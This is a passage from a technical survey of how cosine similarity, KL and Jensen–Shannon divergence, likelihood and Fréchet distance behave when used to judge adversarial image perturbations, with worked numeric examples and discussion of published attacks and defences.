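| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| PNASNet | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

With ResNet-152, the similarity ranges from 0.19 to 0.63 depending on the attack's aim. With the first version of PGD, it ranges from 0.19 to 0.51 depending on the network. Both the aim and the network can matter more than the size of the pixel change. On ResNet-152, FDA with a budget of 4/255 gave a similarity of 0.38, while the first version of PGD with a budget of 16/255 gave 0.46. Using these values to judge visible change would probably rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

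A similarity of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the picture's content is lost. When Ganeshan and colleagues reconstructed images from a late layer of Inception-v3, the reconstruction from a PGD image closely resembled the one from the original image. The final vectors of PGD images also remained useful for tasks such as writing captions.

Features may need centring too. If every image has a large value for the same feature, all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that the geometry of a text encoder's vectors determines whether cosine is reliable, and offers a simple check. The same caution is sensible for image encoders.

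Researchers can centre features by subtracting the mean feature vector of a clean reference set from the feature vectors of both images. Subtracting the adversarial set's own mean from the adversarial features would be a mistake, because it would erase any shift the attack caused in all of them.

### When the angle itself is arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that the angle between two learned vectors has no fixed meaning in some linear recommendation models. These models represent each user and each item as a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two.

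Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every item and dividing the first coordinate of every user by three leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the items are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Doing the same to the second coordinate instead would give −0.8. If the training objective depends only on the dot products, it has the same value for all these versions, so the cosine between items is arbitrary. An objective that penalizes large user vectors and large item vectors separately gives a unique cosine, though not necessarily the one that best matches people's idea of similarity.

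Steck and colleagues proved this only for linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. The features of a classifier such as Inception-v3 can be rescaled in the same way. Doubling one of its 2,048 features and halving the final layer's weights on that feature would leave every label unchanged but alter the cosines. The values are still reproducible for one fixed copy of the network, but comparing them across networks, or treating a value such as 0.9 as "close" everywhere, is unreliable. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over a clean reference set would cancel this rescaling, but it would also amplify features that hardly vary.

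Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from how the models were trained. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, rescaling the coordinates generally changes those lengths, so the arbitrary versions are no longer allowed. Normalizing the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed their directions. The proof requires items that point in enough different directions. With only the two items from the example, each scaled to length 1, some rescalings preserve both lengths but change the cosine from 0 to 0.5. Adding a third item at (1, 0) rules out those rescalings.

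Bouhsine names CLIP as an image encoder that normalizes its vectors during training, which makes it a safer choice for cosine similarity than a network trained only to classify. But CLIP normalizes only the final vector for the whole picture, not vectors from earlier layers or individual patches. It is also trained to compare pictures with captions, not with other pictures. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance, so its average over all pairs sets an upper limit on the FD between the two sets when both measures use the same extractor. These properties don't show that the angles between CLIP's vectors match how similar the pictures look to people.

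### A low cosine can record the attack's effect

In *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), CLIP similarity and visible change lead to opposite conclusions about two attacks. VEAttack targets the vision encoder of large vision-language models, the part that turns a picture into features for the language model. It aims to minimize the cosine similarity between the features of the adversarial image and those of the source. Mei and colleagues compared it with M-Attack, which tries to make models describe a different, chosen picture, and averaged the results over 500 images.

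| Attack | CLIP ViT-L/14 cosine to the source image | L2 distance from the source image |
|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | 0.4443 | 4.3883 |
| M-Attack | 0.5493 | 15.3403 |

The VEAttack images are further from their sources than the M-Attack images by CLIP cosine, but about 3.5 times closer by L2 distance. Mei and colleagues also judged the VEAttack images less visibly altered, noting that M-Attack left word-shaped marks in the sky of one photograph. They did not use a panel of raters, but their judgement agrees with the L2 figures.

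The two attacks probably had different budgets. If the images were 224 by 224 pixels, VEAttack's L2 distance of 4.39 corresponds to a typical change of about 3 steps per colour value, and M-Attack's 15.34 to about 10 steps. A budget of 8/255 would allow a distance of at most 12.2, so M-Attack's must have been larger. The comparison therefore doesn't show that VEAttack would be harder to see at an equal budget. The ranking also depends on the measure. If the pictures had the same mean and standard deviation as the example photograph, their centred pixel cosines would be about 0.999 for VEAttack and 0.986 for M-Attack, the reverse of the order that CLIP gives.

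The low CLIP cosine is expected, because VEAttack was designed to mislead ViT-L/14. Mei and colleagues present it as a success because it means the attack pushed the features away from the picture's original meaning. In a paper that used CLIP cosine to measure closeness to the source, the same value would be a poor result for the attack.

But a low CLIP cosine isn't a reliable sign of a successful attack either. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks that try to make a model give a chosen description. With a budget of 16/255, the average CLIP ViT-L/14 distances between source and adversarial images were almost the same, at 0.492 for M-Attack, 0.496 for FOA-Attack and 0.485 for their own attack, SAGA. The attack success rates on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were 36%, 35% and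 49% respectively, so SAGA succeeded most often even though it moved the features slightly less than the other two.

Kwak and colleagues also checked whether, within each attack, the images whose features had moved furthest were the most effective. They correlated the CLIP distance with a score for how well Gemini's description matched the chosen description. The correlation for SAGA was 0.118, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in the score. The correlations for M-Attack and FOA-Attack were 0.041 and 0.055, too small to distinguish from zero.

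These results are consistent once we consider direction. VEAttack only needs to move CLIP's features away from the source, and the cosine to the source measures how well it did so. An attack that aims for a particular description must move the features in a specific direction, but the cosine to the source is the same for every direction at a given angle, so it can't show whether the attack moved them the right way.

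### Choosing an extractor that the attack did not use

Researchers should choose an extractor that is independent of the attacked model. Otherwise, a low cosine could mean that the picture looks different, that the attack worked, or both. The extractor should also differ from any network the attacker used to create the images. Ideally, it has a different architecture and was trained on different data for a different task, because similar models, such as two versions of CLIP, may share weaknesses.

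An attack can still affect a network that was not used to create the adversarial images. SAGA and the two attacks it was compared with used three CLIP models to create their images. In ViT-L/14, which was not one of the three, the average cosine similarity between source and adversarial images was only about 0.5. In experiments by Ganeshan and colleagues, images that FDA made using VGG-16 with a budget of 16/255 changed Inception-v3's prediction 90.9% of the time, compared with 56.6% when FDA used ResNet-152.

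How far a change carries over to another network also depends on which network the attacker started from. Mei and colleagues tested this on the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, using either the standard CLIP encoder or FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial perturbations. They measured caption quality with the CIDEr score. With a budget of 8/255, images made against standard CLIP cut the score from 115.5 to 3.7 when LLaVA used standard CLIP, but only from 102.4 to 100.4 when it used FARE. Images made against FARE also cut the score with standard CLIP, from 115.5 to 38.7. FARE would therefore have been a fairly independent check on the images made against standard CLIP, but standard CLIP would have been a poor one on the images made against FARE.

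A useful control is to add random noise to the source images, with the same pixel budget as the attack, and measure the feature cosine again. If the noisy images score 0.97 and the adversarial images 0.50, most of the drop comes from the direction of the adversarial perturbation rather than its size. If both score 0.97, the attack affects this extractor no more than random noise does, and the small drop is more likely to come from altering the pixels at all.

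An independent extractor may also be insensitive to differences that people notice. A network trained to match pictures with captions may give nearly the same vector to a room with white walls and one with pale green walls, because few captions mention the walls. A recolouring attack could then score close to 1 even though a person comparing the two pictures side by side would see the difference.

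### Averages and worst cases

Most papers report the average cosine over all pairs, which can hide a few badly altered images. If 95 adversarial images have a cosine of 0.99 and five have a cosine of 0.50, the average is 0.966. The minimum, or the value that 95% of images exceed, would reveal the five low values. The average also depends on whether it includes images that failed to fool the model. If an attack barely changes the images on which it fails, including them raises the average.

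Researchers also need to compute the cosine for each pair before averaging. If they instead average each set's feature vectors and take the cosine between the two means, they are comparing sets, and changes that move different images in opposite directions could cancel out.

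## Computing and reading KL divergence, and the distributions it may compare

KL divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q, over the same possible outcomes. When the outcomes fall into k categories, such as the bins of a histogram, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, write it as

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The formula multiplies each category's probability in P by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then adds up the results. The total is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. It is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 0.10 in one paper and 0.144 in another may be the same result.

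FID always compares Inception features, but KL divergence has no standard input. Researchers have applied it to the colours of two images, a classifier's outputs and whole collections of features. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) applies it to attention maps, which record how much weight a vision-language model gives each part of an image. A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore can't be interpreted unless the paper states which two distributions it compares and in which order.

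### Why the order matters

The formula weights each category by its probability in P. KL(clean‖adversarial) is therefore large when something common in the clean images has become rare in the adversarial ones. KL(adversarial‖clean) is large when the attack has added something that the clean images rarely contain. If an attack adds purple to a photograph that had none, KL(adversarial‖clean) is infinite, while KL(clean‖adversarial) may be small.

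The order of the two distributions in KL divergence can change what a network learns in training. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, trained classifiers that output a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, so that the output could represent different kinds of uncertainty. The training loss pushed the network to spread its probability over everything the target distribution covered only when the target came first. The average error on CIFAR-10 was 14.7% with that order and 7.5% with the network's distribution first.

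### Colour histograms of an image and its source

A colour histogram records what share of an image's pixels falls into each range of colour, or bin. Suppose a source image has a quarter of its pixels in each of four bins. The table shows the KL divergence, in nats, between its histogram and several adversarial histograms.

| Adversarial histogram | KL(clean‖adversarial) | KL(adversarial‖clean) |
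|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.0102 | 0.0101 |
| (0.50, 0, 0.25, 0.25) | infinite | 0.35 |
| The same, with 0.001 in the empty bin | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| The same, with 0.000001 in the empty bin | 2.93 | 0.35 |

In the first row, the two unchanged bins contribute nothing, so the KL divergence is 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.30) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.20) = 0.0102. Swapping the two distributions hardly affects the result for such a small change. In the second row, the attack has removed one colour, so the formula divides by zero.

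The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small amount of probability to empty bins. The amount added can affect the KL divergence more than the attack does. In the last two rows, the images are the same, but the KL divergence more than doubles when the added amount is a thousand times smaller.

Bu and colleagues analyse a more principled version, which adds a constant c to the count in every bin of Q before converting counts to probabilities. The result still depends on the size of the image. With c = 1, the histogram with the missing colour gives 1.21 nats for a 32 by 32 pixel image and 2.19 nats for a 224 by 224 pixel image, because one added pixel is a smaller share of the larger image.

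Akan and colleagues used colour histograms to check their "just noticeable difference" attack. On CIFAR-10, they computed the KL divergence from each source image's histogram to that of its adversarial image. They did the same for three earlier attacks and for a version of their own attack without the terms that keep pixels in range and neighbouring pixels similar. They then plotted a smoothed distribution of the values for each method, and those for the full attack clustered most tightly around zero.

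Their printed formula has a minus sign in front of the sum, but the ratio inside the logarithm is not inverted to match. Taken literally, the formula would turn the 0.0102 in the table into −0.0102, and no value could be positive. The correct formula either drops the minus sign or inverts the ratio. The error is probably a misprint, since they interpret values near zero as the smallest divergences.

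A bigger obstacle to comparing their results with others is that they don't state the number of bins or how they treated empty ones. The largest change in an image averaged 0.004, which is about one step on the 0–255 scale if their pixel values run from 0 to 1. Brightening an image by one step moves every colour value into a new bin if each channel has 256 bins, but only about one value in 32 if each channel has eight. The KL divergence for the same attack could therefore be very small or rather large, depending on the number of bins.

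Using finer bins also leaves more of them empty. A histogram that gives every 8-bit colour its own bin has about 16.8 million bins, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels.

KL divergence between colour histograms compares only the mix of colours. The histograms ignore where the colours are, so shuffling an image's pixels does not change the value. The measure also puts recolouring attacks such as *ColorFool* at a disadvantage, because they change the mix of colours on purpose. A high value for such an attack confirms that the colours changed but does not show that the result looks unnatural.

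### A classifier's answers to the two images

A classifier usually gives a probability for every label, and these probabilities also form a distribution. Suppose the probabilities for panda, gibbon and bear are (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) on a source image and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) on the adversarial image. The KL divergence is 3.9 nats with the clean output first and 2.4 nats with the adversarial output first. If random noise of the same size changes the output only to (0.88, 0.09, 0.03), the KL divergence with the clean output first is about 0.003 nats. The two altered images may look equally close to the source, but the adversarial image's output KL is more than a thousand times larger.

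This kind of KL divergence is common in defences. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a training method called TRADES, which minimizes

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term penalizes wrong answers on the clean image x. The second penalizes the difference between the classifier's outputs on x and x′, where x′ is the image within the perturbation budget that changes the output most. The factor 1/λ controls the weight of the second term.

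Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for L. For a given clean output, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on x′, so both give the same x′. The search for x′ starts from the source image plus a little random noise, because the difference is smallest at the source itself, where the gradient is zero.

Later papers usually write the second term as a KL divergence, but the order of the two outputs varies. *SORA* (2026) puts the clean output first and gives the term a weight of 6, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the adversarial output first. Zhang and colleagues allow either order in training, but readers comparing reported values need to know which order each paper used.

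The results of TRADES also show why output KL cannot measure naturalness. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy on attacked images from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.3% to 81.7%. The training teaches the classifier to give similar outputs for an image and its altered copy. For the same pair of images, output KL would therefore usually be lower with the classifier trained at the higher weight, although the images would look no more natural.

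Output KL is not a precise measure of the attack's success either. Moving the classifier's output from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes the predicted class but gives a KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats. Moving it from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.40) gives 0.46 nats without changing the class.

With many classes, most of the KL divergence can come from labels that play no part in the answer. *THAT* (2021) points out that a typical ImageNet output has a few large probabilities and nearly 1,000 tiny ones, and that the tiny ones dominate the sum in TRADES. Suppose the top label keeps a probability of 0.9 and the other 999 labels share the rest equally. If an attack cuts half of those small probabilities to a hundredth of their value and the other half absorb the difference, the KL divergence is about 0.2 nats, even though the top label and its probability haven't changed. *D2R* (2025), a training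 defence, treats this sensitivity to subtle changes in probability as an advantage.

### Feature vectors treated as probabilities

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) uses KL divergence to detect adversarial images from their features. It rescales each feature vector so that its entries are positive and add up to 1, which allows the formula to be applied even though the entries are not the probabilities of any event. It also computes a prototype for each class, which is the average of that class's feature vectors.

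The detector then classifies an image in two ways. One picks the class whose prototype has the smallest KL divergence to the image's feature vector, with the prototype as the first argument. The other picks the class whose prototype differs from the feature vector by more than a threshold in the fewest features. Li and Shoukry expect KL divergence to respond to small changes across many features, and the count to respond to large changes in a few. If the two methods choose different classes, the detector flags the image as an attack.

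They prove that an attack cannot mislead both methods at once under certain conditions, including a limit on how far the features move and a large enough gap between the class prototypes. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the detector caught 97% of the adversarial images, and 96% of the images it flagged were adversarial. With CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, it caught 94% of the adversarial images, but 29% of the images it flagged were clean.

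KoALA does not use the source image, so its KL divergence cannot measure how much an image has changed. The detector relies on disagreement between the two methods, so no particular KL value marks an image as adversarial. A low value means only that the image's features resemble the average for some class, which may be the wrong one.

### Whole sets under a Gaussian assumption

KL divergence can also compare a set of adversarial images with a reference set. The simplest way is to fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each set, as FID does. For Gaussians with means m₀ and m₁, covariances C₀ and C₁, and d features, the formula is

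KL(N₀‖N₁) = ½ [Tr(C₁⁻¹C₀) + (m₁ − m₀)ᵀ C₁⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀) − d + ln(det C₁ / det C₀)]

Here C₁⁻¹ is the inverse of the second covariance matrix, and det is the determinant, which for uncorrelated features is the product of their variances.

The two-feature example from the discussion of FID shows the effect of the order. The clean features have mean (0, 0) and variances of 1, and the adversarial features have mean (0.5, 0) and variances of 1.44 and 1. With the adversarial set first:

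½ [2.44 + 0.25 − 2 − ln 1.44] = 0.163 nats

With the clean set first:

½ [(1/1.44 + 1) + 0.25/1.44 − 2 + ln 1.44] = 0.116 nats

The FID was 0.29 in both directions. The two KL values differ because the formula measures the shift in the mean relative to the spread of the second set, and the adversarial set is more spread out.

An advantage of measuring relative to spread is that doubling a feature in both sets leaves the KL divergence the same, although it changes the FID and the cosine similarities. However, the KL divergence also gives great weight to features that hardly vary. If a clean feature has a standard deviation of 0.01 and an attack shifts its mean by 0.01, this adds 0.5 nats to KL(adversarial‖clean) but only 0.0001 to the FID. Such a shift may be a useful sign of tampering, but it may not be visible.

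When a set has fewer images than features, its covariance matrix is singular, so its determinant is zero and it has no inverse. The Gaussian KL formula, which uses the inverse, then gives no usable number, but FID stays finite.

Adding a small constant to the diagonal of both covariance matrices makes them invertible, but this is a form of smoothing, and the divergence depends on the constant chosen. Suppose the first set has a variance of 0.01 in one direction and the second has none. That direction contributes 3.8 nats with a constant of 0.001 and about 5,000 with a constant of 0.000001. It is safer to reduce the features to a few dozen directions before fitting the Gaussians, provided that both sets have many more images than directions. With either method, the formula, like FID, cannot distinguish sets that have the same mean and covariance.

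### Estimating the distributions without that assumption

Dropping the Gaussian assumption means estimating how probability is spread over the whole feature space. A histogram is unworkable for this because almost every image would be alone in its cell. Splitting each of 2,048 features into just two bins creates 2²⁰⁴⁸ cells, a 617-digit number.

The difficulty remains even with very few categories, because rare outcomes can greatly increase KL divergence. Bu and colleagues proved that no estimator is reliable for all pairs of distributions, however many samples it uses. Suppose P gives each of two outcomes a probability of one half, and Q gives the first outcome a probability of either one in a million or one in a billion. A thousand samples from Q would almost certainly look the same in both cases, but the KL divergence is 6.2 nats in the first case and 9.7 in the second. Reliable estimates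 require an upper limit on the ratio Pᵢ/Qᵢ.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on lower bounds for KL(P‖Q) computed from N samples of Q. If a method's lower bounds must hold with high confidence for any distributions, they can hardly ever exceed ln N, even when P is fully known.

The proof replaces Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The KL divergence from P to this mixture is at most ln N. But N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from P, in which case they look just like draws from Q. A cautious method must therefore allow for the possibility that a sample that looks like Q came from the mixture.

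*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit when both distributions are known only through samples, as with two sets of images. With 2,000 images in each set, the limit is 7.6 nats, and a million per set would raise it only to 13.8 nats.

To claim that the two distributions are close, one needs a guarantee that the divergence is small, which is no easier to get. If one clean image in a million has a property that no adversarial image can have, KL(clean‖adversarial) is infinite, but a test with a few thousand images would almost certainly include no clean image with that property.

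Researchers can still make rough comparisons after reducing each image to a few numbers. *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM* (2025) did this for sets of electron-microscope images and found that relative KL values stayed fairly consistent when the method's settings changed. But reducing the data can hide differences and cannot create them, so the true KL divergence of the reduced data is at most that of the original images. A low value after reduction is therefore weak evidence that two sets are alike.

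### High likelihood for unnatural images

Some generative models assign a probability density, or likelihood, to any picture. Even when such a model is trained on clean images, a high likelihood can be a very unreliable sign that an adversarial image looks normal. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed this problem with a model called Glow, which was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on other pictures. The table gives the average number of bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

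| Pictures given to the CIFAR-10 model | Bits per colour value |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| Photographs of house numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Images of a single constant colour | 0.589 |

The model assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on, and a still higher one to blank images. Two other types of generative model also assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. Making photographs greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood.

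This mistake would not arise with the KL divergence itself, because likelihood gives only one of its two terms. KL(Q‖P) equals the average number of bits needed to encode pictures from Q with a model of P, minus the entropy of Q, which is the number needed with a perfect model of Q. House numbers take few bits to encode with the CIFAR-10 model, but a Glow model trained on house numbers needed even fewer, only 2.057 bits per colour value. The KL divergence from the house numbers to the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least about 0.33 bits per colour value, or roughly 1,000 bits per picture. This estimate has no guarantee, and it requires a second generative model, which an attack paper with 1,000 adversarial images has too few images to train well.

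More recent generative models have the same problem with likelihood. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) found that diffusion models assign the highest likelihoods to blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, even though the training data contained no cartoons. On a dataset of faces, the likelihood estimates were 97% correlated with the amount of information in the image. Blurring a picture raised its likelihood, so an image attacked in a way that smooths away detail could score better than the original photograph.

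Another approach is to test whether an image's likelihood is typical of clean images, neither too low nor too high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed such a test, which caught several of the cases that plain likelihood had missed. But a typical likelihood doesn't guarantee a natural image. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, gives the example of a fair coin, where every sequence of ten tosses has the same probability. Ten tails in a row is therefore as typical by this standard as an ordinary mixture of heads and tails, though it looks much more suspicious.

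Theis argues that both approaches are unsuitable because they measure how probable an image would be if it came from the clean distribution, when the goal is to find out whether it did. A divergence suits that goal better, but it compares distributions, and a single adversarial image is not a distribution. Researchers can build a distribution from the image by counting its colours or cutting it into patches, but the result then depends on the method they choose. Some attacks, such as the one in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), avoid this problem by sampling from a learned distribution of images around the source.

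### When Jensen–Shannon divergence helps

Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the dependence on order and the infinite values. It compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is positive wherever P or Q is positive, so the formula never divides a positive probability by zero. The result lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.693 nats). For the four-bin histogram with the missing colour, it is 0.108 nats without smoothing. The divergence is therefore a sensible default for colour histograms and for classifier outputs with probabilities close to zero.

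Averaging the two directions of KL divergence gives a symmetric measure, but it is still infinite if either direction is. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) uses such an average to compare the mean feature vectors of different groups of images.

Jensen–Shannon divergence, like KL divergence, depends on the choice of distributions and bins, and it measures the classifier's reaction when computed from a classifier's outputs. It has no simple formula for two Gaussians, because their average is generally not a Gaussian. Any two distributions that don't overlap have the maximum divergence, ln 2, however far apart they are. In a histogram over 2,048 features, two separate samples of clean images would rarely share a cell, so their divergence would also be close to ln 2.

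## Where the three measures agree and disagree

Two inequalities connect FID, cosine similarity and KL divergence when all three use the same features. Under certain conditions, a high cosine similarity guarantees a low Fréchet distance, and so does a low KL divergence. FID doesn't meet these conditions, because Inception feature vectors have neither a fixed length nor a Gaussian distribution. The guarantees also don't work in reverse, since a low Fréchet distance can occur with a low cosine similarity or a high KL divergence.

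### How far paired images can limit the Fréchet distance

As noted in the discussion of FID, the score against the source images cannot exceed the average squared distance between paired feature vectors. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂², lies between the two. It is the smallest average squared distance that any pairing of the N adversarial vectors aᵢ with the N source vectors bᵢ can achieve, including the pairing of each image with its own source:

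‖m − m_w‖² ≤ FD ≤ W₂² ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

The left-hand inequality holds because the covariance term in the Fréchet distance is never negative. Gelbrich proved the middle inequality, now known as Gelbrich's bound, in *On a Formula for the L2 Wasserstein Metric between Measures* (1990). According to *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023), the bound also follows from an earlier result by Dowson and Landau.

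The bound holds even if the features aren't Gaussian, although the Fréchet distance compares fitted Gaussians. *Adapted Optimal Transport between Filtered Gaussian Processes* (2026) states it for any distributions with finite second moments, which every finite set of images has. The bound requires both measures to use the same extractor, the reference set to consist of the source images, and the covariances to be computed by dividing by N. Dividing by N − 1, as FID code usually does, can push the Fréchet distance above the bound by about 0.1% for 1,000 images.

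If the reference set contains other clean photographs, a weaker limit still applies, because the square root of the Fréchet distance (FD) obeys the triangle inequality. For example, if the FD is at most 0.10 between the adversarial images and their sources, and 0.20 between the sources and the reference set, then the FD between the adversarial images and the reference set is at most (√0.10 + √0.20)² ≈ 0.58.

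### From a mean cosine to a Fréchet distance

For feature vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, as noted for CLIP. Averaging over all pairs and applying Gelbrich's bound gives

FD ≤ 2(1 − mean cosine)

A mean cosine of 0.95 therefore limits the FD on those features to 0.10, and a mean of 0.99 limits it to 0.02. If every vector had a length of 20, the limit at 0.95 would be 40, because squared distances grow with the square of the length. If the lengths can vary freely, the cosine alone sets no limit. To guarantee these limits, researchers need to rescale each vector to length 1 before computing the FD.

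An FD of 0.10 is not necessarily negligible, because distances between unit-length vectors are always small. For such vectors, the FD is at most 2(1 − mean cosine) under any pairing of the images, even a random one. If adversarial images and randomly chosen source images have a mean cosine of 0.60, the FD cannot exceed 0.80 whatever the attack did. The cosine between each image and its own source adds information only when it is higher than the cosine between random pairs.

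### From a KL divergence to a Fréchet distance

An inequality by the mathematician Michel Talagrand gives a similar limit based on KL divergence. Mikulincer (2019), in *Stability of Talagrand's Gaussian transport-entropy inequality via the Föllmer process*, states it for a standard Gaussian, which has a mean of zero and uncorrelated features with variances of 1. If the clean features have this distribution, combining the inequality with Gelbrich's bound gives

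FD ≤ W₂² ≤ 2 KL(adversarial‖clean)

The earlier two-feature example satisfies this condition. Its KL(adversarial‖clean) was 0.163 nats, so the limit on its FD is twice that, 0.325, and its actual FD was 0.29. The order of the distributions matters, because KL(clean‖adversarial) was 0.116 nats, and twice that is 0.233, which is less than the actual FD. Mikulincer notes that the adversarial distribution reaches the limit W₂² = 2 KL only if it is a shifted copy of the clean one. In the example, the attack also increased the variance of one feature, so the FD is below the limit.

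The condition is easier to meet when the KL divergence is calculated with the formula for two fitted Gaussians. Researchers can subtract the clean mean from all the features and rescale them so that the clean covariance matrix becomes the identity matrix. Both measures are then calculated from the same pair of fitted Gaussians, so the limit holds even if the original features are not Gaussian. But an FD on rescaled features is not comparable with an ordinary FID.

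Without rescaling, the limit depends on how much the clean features vary. *On the mean speed of convergence of empirical and occupation measures* (2011) gives the factor as 2σ² instead of 2, where σ² is the largest variance in any direction. The factor must scale with σ² because doubling every feature quadruples the Fréchet distance but leaves the KL divergence unchanged.

If the clean features are far from Gaussian, the KL divergence can be tiny even when the Fréchet distance is large. Suppose a feature equals 1,000 in one of 10,000 clean images and 0 in the rest, and an attack increases the number of images with the value 1,000 to two. KL(adversarial‖clean) is only about 0.00004 nats, but the Fréchet distance is about 17. Biswas and Mackey (2021), in *Bounding Wasserstein distance with couplings*, warn that a small KL divergence alone does not guarantee similar means or covariances.

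Conversely, the Fréchet distance can be 0 while KL divergence is infinite, as in the earlier example of a feature that follows a bell curve in the clean set but is always −1 or +1 in the adversarial set. KL(adversarial‖clean) is infinite there because a continuous distribution gives no probability to any exact value. W₂² is about 0.40, a difference the Fréchet distance misses because it treats both distributions as Gaussian.

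### Five changes that separate the measures

The table compares the measures on five artificial changes. Except in entries about pixels or colours, it uses two uncorrelated Gaussian features with mean (2, 0) and variances of 1. The FD and the KL divergence compare the whole adversarial set with its source images, while the cosine compares each adversarial image with its own source.

| Change | FD | Paired cosine | KL(adversarial‖clean), in nats |
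|---|---|---|---|
| Swap images between pairs at random | 0 | 0.71 on average | 0 |
| Multiply every feature by 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Shuffle the pixels within each image | Depends on the extractor | About 0 for centred pixels | 0 for colour histograms |
| Shift every feature vector by (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.97 for an image at the mean | 0.125 |
| Ruin one image in 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.9998 on average, −1 for the ruined image | 0.00003 |

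**Swapping images** leaves the set as a whole unchanged, so the FD and the KL divergence are 0, but the average squared distance between paired feature vectors rises to 4. If an attack swapped every photograph of a panda with one of a bus, a good classifier would label the new pictures correctly. An evaluation that used the old labels would wrongly count almost every picture as a successful attack, and the FID would be 0.

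DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, tested a milder version with 10,000 pictures of simple shapes, each with a description such as the shape's position. They swapped descriptions between pairs of pictures, affecting 30% of the set, and FID stayed constant however poorly the descriptions matched the pictures. They proposed appending a vector for the description to each image's feature vector before computing the Fréchet distance. For adversarial images, researchers could append the source image's features instead. In the two-feature example, this would raise the distance after random swapping from 0 to 2.34.

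The problem also arises with real image generators. *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance* (Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues, 2021) compared models that convert one picture into another. On a dataset of faces, MUNIT produced more realistic pictures than Pix2Pix, and its outputs were closer to the real faces as a set. But MUNIT's outputs bore no relation to the pictures it was supposed to convert.

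Multiplying the features by 1.5 lengthens the vectors without changing their direction, so every cosine is exactly 1. The mean moves from (2, 0) to (3, 0), which adds 1 to the FD, and both standard deviations rise from 1 to 1.5, which adds another 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The average squared distance between pairs is also 1.5, so Gelbrich's bound holds with equality. Rescaling all the vectors to length 1 would reduce the FD to 0, so this change matters only if the length of a feature vector carries useful information.

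**Shuffling an image's pixels** destroys the picture but leaves the colour histogram unchanged. The centred pixel cosine between the original and shuffled images falls to about 0, while the raw cosine for the example photograph used earlier would still be about 0.83. The FD should be high if the feature extractor is a network that responds to shapes and textures, but it would be 0 if the extractor measured only average colour.

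If every vector shifts by 0.5 in the same direction, the average squared distance, the FD and twice the KL divergence are all 0.25, so both inequalities become equalities. The cosine similarity also depends on the direction of the shift. For an image at the clean mean, moving from (2, 0) to (2, 0.5) lowers the cosine to 0.97, but moving to (2.5, 0) leaves it at 1.

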